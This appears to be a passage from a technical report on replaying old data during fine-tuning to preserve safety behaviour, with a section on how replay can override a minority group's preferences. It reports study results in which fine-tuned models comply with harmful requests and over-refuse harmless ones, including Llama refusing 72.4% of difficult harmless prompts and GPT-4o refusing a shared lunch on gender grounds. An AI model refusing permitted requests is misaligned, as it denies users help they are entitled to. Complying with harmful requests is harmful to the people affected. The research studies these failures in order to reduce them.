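Replay helps most when the new text is very unlike the old. Training on maths problems causes a lot of forgetting, but mixing in 1% old text removes nearly all of the part that depends on the replay ratio. Replay helps less with Wikipedia, which already resembles the pretraining data. The constant E, about 0.05, remains at any ratio. Bethune and colleagues think it comes from restarting training at a higher learning rate than the one pretraining ended with.

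The formula also suggests that forgetting decreases with smaller samples and larger models. With the constants for scientific papers, a tenth as much new text halves the middle term, and a model ten times larger divides it by about 5.5. But it is risky to extrapolate from 1.27 billion parameters to a current model, or from millions of tokens to a few hundred pairs.

Replaying pretraining text can protect what a model learned in pretraining, as it did for InstructGPT. It is unlikely to protect refusals, because the model learned those later and refusing a harmful request is very different from predicting general text.

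The variety of old data matters as well as its share. Cahyawijaya and colleagues adapted BLOOMZ, a multilingual model with 560 million parameters, to seven local languages of Indonesia, including Javanese and Balinese. They had only about 2,000 translated sentences per language pair. The table gives average scores on sentiment tests.

| Training | English and Indonesian | Local languages |
|---|---|---|
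| None | 61.2 | 37.7 |
| Without replay | 53.3 | 45.5 |
| With 100,000 old examples | 64.2 | 50.8 |

Replaying old examples also improved results in the new languages, probably because it helped the model retain its ability to answer questions. The model forgot less as the number of different old examples grew, even though old examples always made up half of each batch. With 1,000 old examples, each would have appeared about 800 times during the run, compared with eight times when there were 100,000. A small project that repeats the same five or ten old pairs could see similar forgetting.

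### Safety: how many old examples?

Safety training can fail after a few thousand new examples. Alssum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 maths word problems. Afterwards, it complied with 66.0% of harmful requests. Compliance was 46.4% after fine-tuning on programming tasks but 6.2% after fine-tuning on sentences from film reviews, so the damage depends heavily on the new data.

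Their most reliable remedy was dark experience replay (DER). For each old example, DER stores the safe model's scores for every possible next token. It then penalises the model for moving away from those scores:

L = L_new + λ · (difference from the stored scores)²

With 250 old examples, compliance after the maths training was 0.5%. Maths accuracy was 22.0%, compared with 24.8% without replay.

In a harder test, a tenth of the new training data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. The model then complied with 76.7% of harmful requests without replay, 3.5% with 50 old examples, 2.4% with 150 and 2.3% with 250. Fifty old examples made up 1% of the mixture, and raising that share to nearly 5% added little protection. But for a project with 500 target pairs, 1% means only five old pairs, which can't cover many kinds of harm. The experiment doesn't show whether the share or the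 number of old examples matters more, because the amount of new data stayed the same.

Replay also made the model more cautious. In the test with harmful training data, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, compared with 1.3% without replay. Another method needed no old examples and instead matched the safe model's internal activations on the new maths data. It kept compliance with harmful requests at 2.7% and over-refusal at 3.0%. But when the harmful share of the new data rose from 10% to 20%, compliance rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for DER.

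### Self-generated replay

Developers rarely publish the data they used for safety training, so someone adapting an open model usually has no old data to replay. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) has the model produce a substitute by writing safety-related questions and answering them. It filters out questions that are repetitive, garbled or off topic, then uses a separate safety model to find unsafe answers, which it replaces with safe ones.

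Four models were fine-tuned on maths, common-sense and medical questions, with safety data making up 10% of the mixture. The table shows the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning, averaged across five tasks. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets.

| Safety data added | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
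| Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| The model's original data | 0.60% | – | – | – |
| Self-generated, with corrections | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

For OLMo 2, the only one of the four models with public safety data, the self-generated data worked about as well as the original safety data. Adding the wrong data was much worse than adding none. Adding BeaverTails raised Llama 3's harmful answers fivefold, which Fang and colleagues attribute to noisy, low-quality examples. BeaverTails also includes deliberately harmful answers, and Alssum and colleagues took the harmful examples in their harder test from it.

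Most of the drop in Llama 3's harmful answers came from correcting the unsafe answers in its self-generated data. Without any filtering or correction, that data lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 6.28% to 5.91%. Filtering the questions and removing the unsafe answers lowered it to 4.99%, and replacing those answers with safe ones lowered it to 0.58%. The method therefore went beyond preventing forgetting and taught Llama 3 to handle requests it had previously handled badly.

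More replay data did not always help. After maths training, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on one test rose from 0.86% at a replay ratio of 10% to 8.07% at 30%. This contradicts the simplest reading of the study's mathematical guarantee, in which part of the error shrinks as r/(1 − r) grows. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much added data weakens the model's ability to distinguish what is unsafe. A shortage of corrected answers could also explain the rise. The researchers wanted these to make up half of the replay data if they had enough, but fewer than 10% of the self-generated answers were unsafe and available to correct. A larger replay set might therefore contain a smaller share of corrected answers, which help most.

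Fang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so it is unclear how many harmless requests the safer models would refuse.

### Keeping old behaviour or teaching new behaviour?

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's October 2026 study separates two things that replay can do. The model can learn from the answers in the old examples, or it can learn to keep its outputs on them close to the original model's. Their loss includes a switch for each:

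L = L_new + b · L_examples + a · (difference from the original model's outputs)²

Setting b to 1 trains the model on the example answers, and setting a to 1 trains it to match the old outputs, as in DER. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on programming, German summaries and science questions in turn. Throughout, they replayed the same 500 examples: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. The table shows averages over three task orders. Over-refusal is the share of difficult harmless prompts that the model refused.

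| Training | Mistral, harmful compliance | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, harmful compliance | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Example answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching old outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Compared with the original Mistral, training on the example answers cut harmful compliance by 51.1 points but raised over-refusal by 53.4. Matching the old outputs changed these rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points, respectively. Matching therefore came closer to preserving what the model had learned, while training on the example answers made Mistral much stricter.

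Whether the original model's behavior is worth preserving depends on the model. Mistral complied with about half of harmful requests before any adaptation, and matching its outputs preserved most of that fault. Llama refused 72.4% of the difficult harmless prompts, and fine-tuning without replay cut this to 11.1%. This drop is also forgetting, but many users would welcome it if harmful compliance had not risen too.

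The strength of replay in this study depended on how the losses were averaged as well as on the ratio of old to new data. Old examples made up 9.1% of the mixture, so ordinary averaging would give them a weight of 0.1 relative to the new data. But Ruellan and Benavides-Prado averaged the old and new losses separately within each small batch. Whenever a batch contained an old example, the old data counted as much as all the new data in that batch. The old data's weight was therefore probably several times 0.1, which may partly explain the sharp rise in over-refusal. They didn't vary the number of old examples, so a smaller set might have been enough.

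Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests helped a little. In two task orders with both kinds of training, Mistral's over-refusal was 11 to 15 points lower with the equal mix, but its harmful compliance was 1 to 6 points higher. Scores on the new tasks hardly differed between methods, so a developer who checked only those scores would not notice that a model was refusing most of the difficult harmless requests.

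Inspecting the model's internals cannot replace these tests. In Mistral, matching old outputs kept the internal refusal signal almost unchanged (similarity of 0.98 to the original), yet the model still complied with 46.7% of harmful requests. Training on example answers changed the signal much more (similarity of 0.72) but almost eliminated compliance with them.

The table brings the studies together, with every ratio expressed as a share of the mixture.

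| Study | What the model was learning | Old data and its share | What replay protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bethune and colleagues | Specialist text | Pretraining text, 1% | Prediction of general text |
| Cahyawijaya and colleagues | Seven Indonesian local languages | Old instructions, 50% | Sentiment tests in English and Indonesian |
| Alssum and colleagues | Maths, film reviews or code | Safety examples, 4.8% | Refusal of harmful requests |
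| Fang and colleagues | Maths, common-sense or medical questions | Self-generated safety examples, 10% | Refusal of harmful requests |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Code, German summaries and science questions | Safety examples, 9.1% | Refusal, with more over-refusal when training on example answers |

### When old data contradicts the group

Replaying old data is fairly safe when the new data is about maths, because a correct solution rarely conflicts with refusing to help build a weapon. Replay is riskier when the new data records a group's preferences, because on questions where the group and the majority want different answers, old preference pairs teach the model to favour the majority's answer.

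Suppose members of the group prefer answer B to answer A 90% of the time, while the majority prefers B only 10% of the time. If a share r of the pairs on this question carries the majority's label, B wins this share of the mixed comparisons:

(1 − r) × 0.9 + r × 0.1 = 0.9 − 0.8r

The preference for B falls to 0.82 when r is 0.1 and disappears when r is 0.5. These results and the table below are derived mathematically rather than measured in experiments. The table shows how often the trained model would answer B, calculated from the exact solution for the earlier example in which the reference model favours A by 187 to 1, with β at 0.3.

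| Share of pairs with the majority's label | B's share of comparisons | B's share of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 89% |
| 1% | 89% | 86% |
| 5% | 86% | 69% |
| 10% | 82% | 46% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5% |

A 10% share of old labels lowers the preference for the group's answer, B, by only 8 points in the data, but it nearly halves how often the model answers B. The effect is so large because the reference model already gives A a higher probability. With β at 0.2, the model would still answer B 91% of the time with the same share of old labels, but it would be less protected against forgetting.

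The effect of replay on a disputed question depends on the old data's share of the pairs about that question, which can be very different from the overall replay ratio. In a project with 500 target pairs and 56 old ones, the overall ratio is 10%. If all 500 target pairs concern the disputed question and only three of the old pairs do, the preference for B stays at 89.5%. But if only 50 of the target pairs concern it and all 56 old pairs do, the majority supplies 53% of the relevant labels. B's share then falls to 48%, so the mixture favours the majority's answer even though 90% of all the pairs came from the group.

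DPO makes this worse. At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so the loss is the same for every pair, including old pairs that the model already gets right. Replaying such a pair therefore pushes the model further towards the pair's preferred answer rather than keeping it where it is. On a disputed question, the model could end up more biased towards the majority than before. Training the model to match its old outputs has no effect until it begins to drift, but on a disputed question this would still work against the change the group wants.

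The risk is greatest for social groups that share a language with the majority, because old and new pairs can contain nearly identical prompts. The conflict is less direct for language communities, because the old pairs are usually in English, but it can still occur since English preferences carry over to other languages.

### Choosing what to replay

The old data should therefore cover behaviours that the group does not dispute. Good candidates are arithmetic, programming, following precise instructions, and refusing clearly dangerous requests, such as help with making a bomb. The data should also include helpful answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous, to limit over-refusal. Advice about family, religion, gender or manners is much riskier to include.

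Refusals need checking too, because groups can disagree about what is inappropriate. In one of the taarof scenarios, GPT-4o refused a shared lunch because of gender, and replay could preserve that kind of answer by mistake. Self-generated replay has a similar weakness, because the model writes its own answers and these are likely to reflect its existing bias on any disputed topic. The safety model that flags unsafe answers may share that bias.

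At this scale, members of the group can review every old pair. Suppose each reviewer chooses the majority's answer on 10% of disputed pairs and 90% of undisputed ones. A single reviewer would then keep 10% of the disputed pairs. Keeping a pair only if at least two of three reviewers agree with its label would keep about 3% of the disputed pairs and 97% of the undisputed ones. Reviewing 56 pairs this way takes 168 judgements, about a third of the number needed to collect 500 new pairs with one judgement each.

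For a project with 500 target pairs, a reasonable starting point would be 26 to 56 reviewed old pairs, or about 5% to 10% of the combined data, which is close to the ratios in the safety studies. The 1% result for general text is a poor guide because it would mean only five old pairs, too few to cover the behaviours worth protecting. However, all these ratios come from replay studies that trained models to imitate text or match stored outputs, not to learn from preference pairs. The new data in those studies also did not contradict the old preferences in the way a minority's preferences might.

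A developer should therefore try several ratios, including zero, and at each one measure harmful compliance, over-refusal and agreement with new judgements from the group. If agreement falls as the ratio rises, the replay set probably still contains disputed pairs, and removing them is likely to work better than reducing replay.
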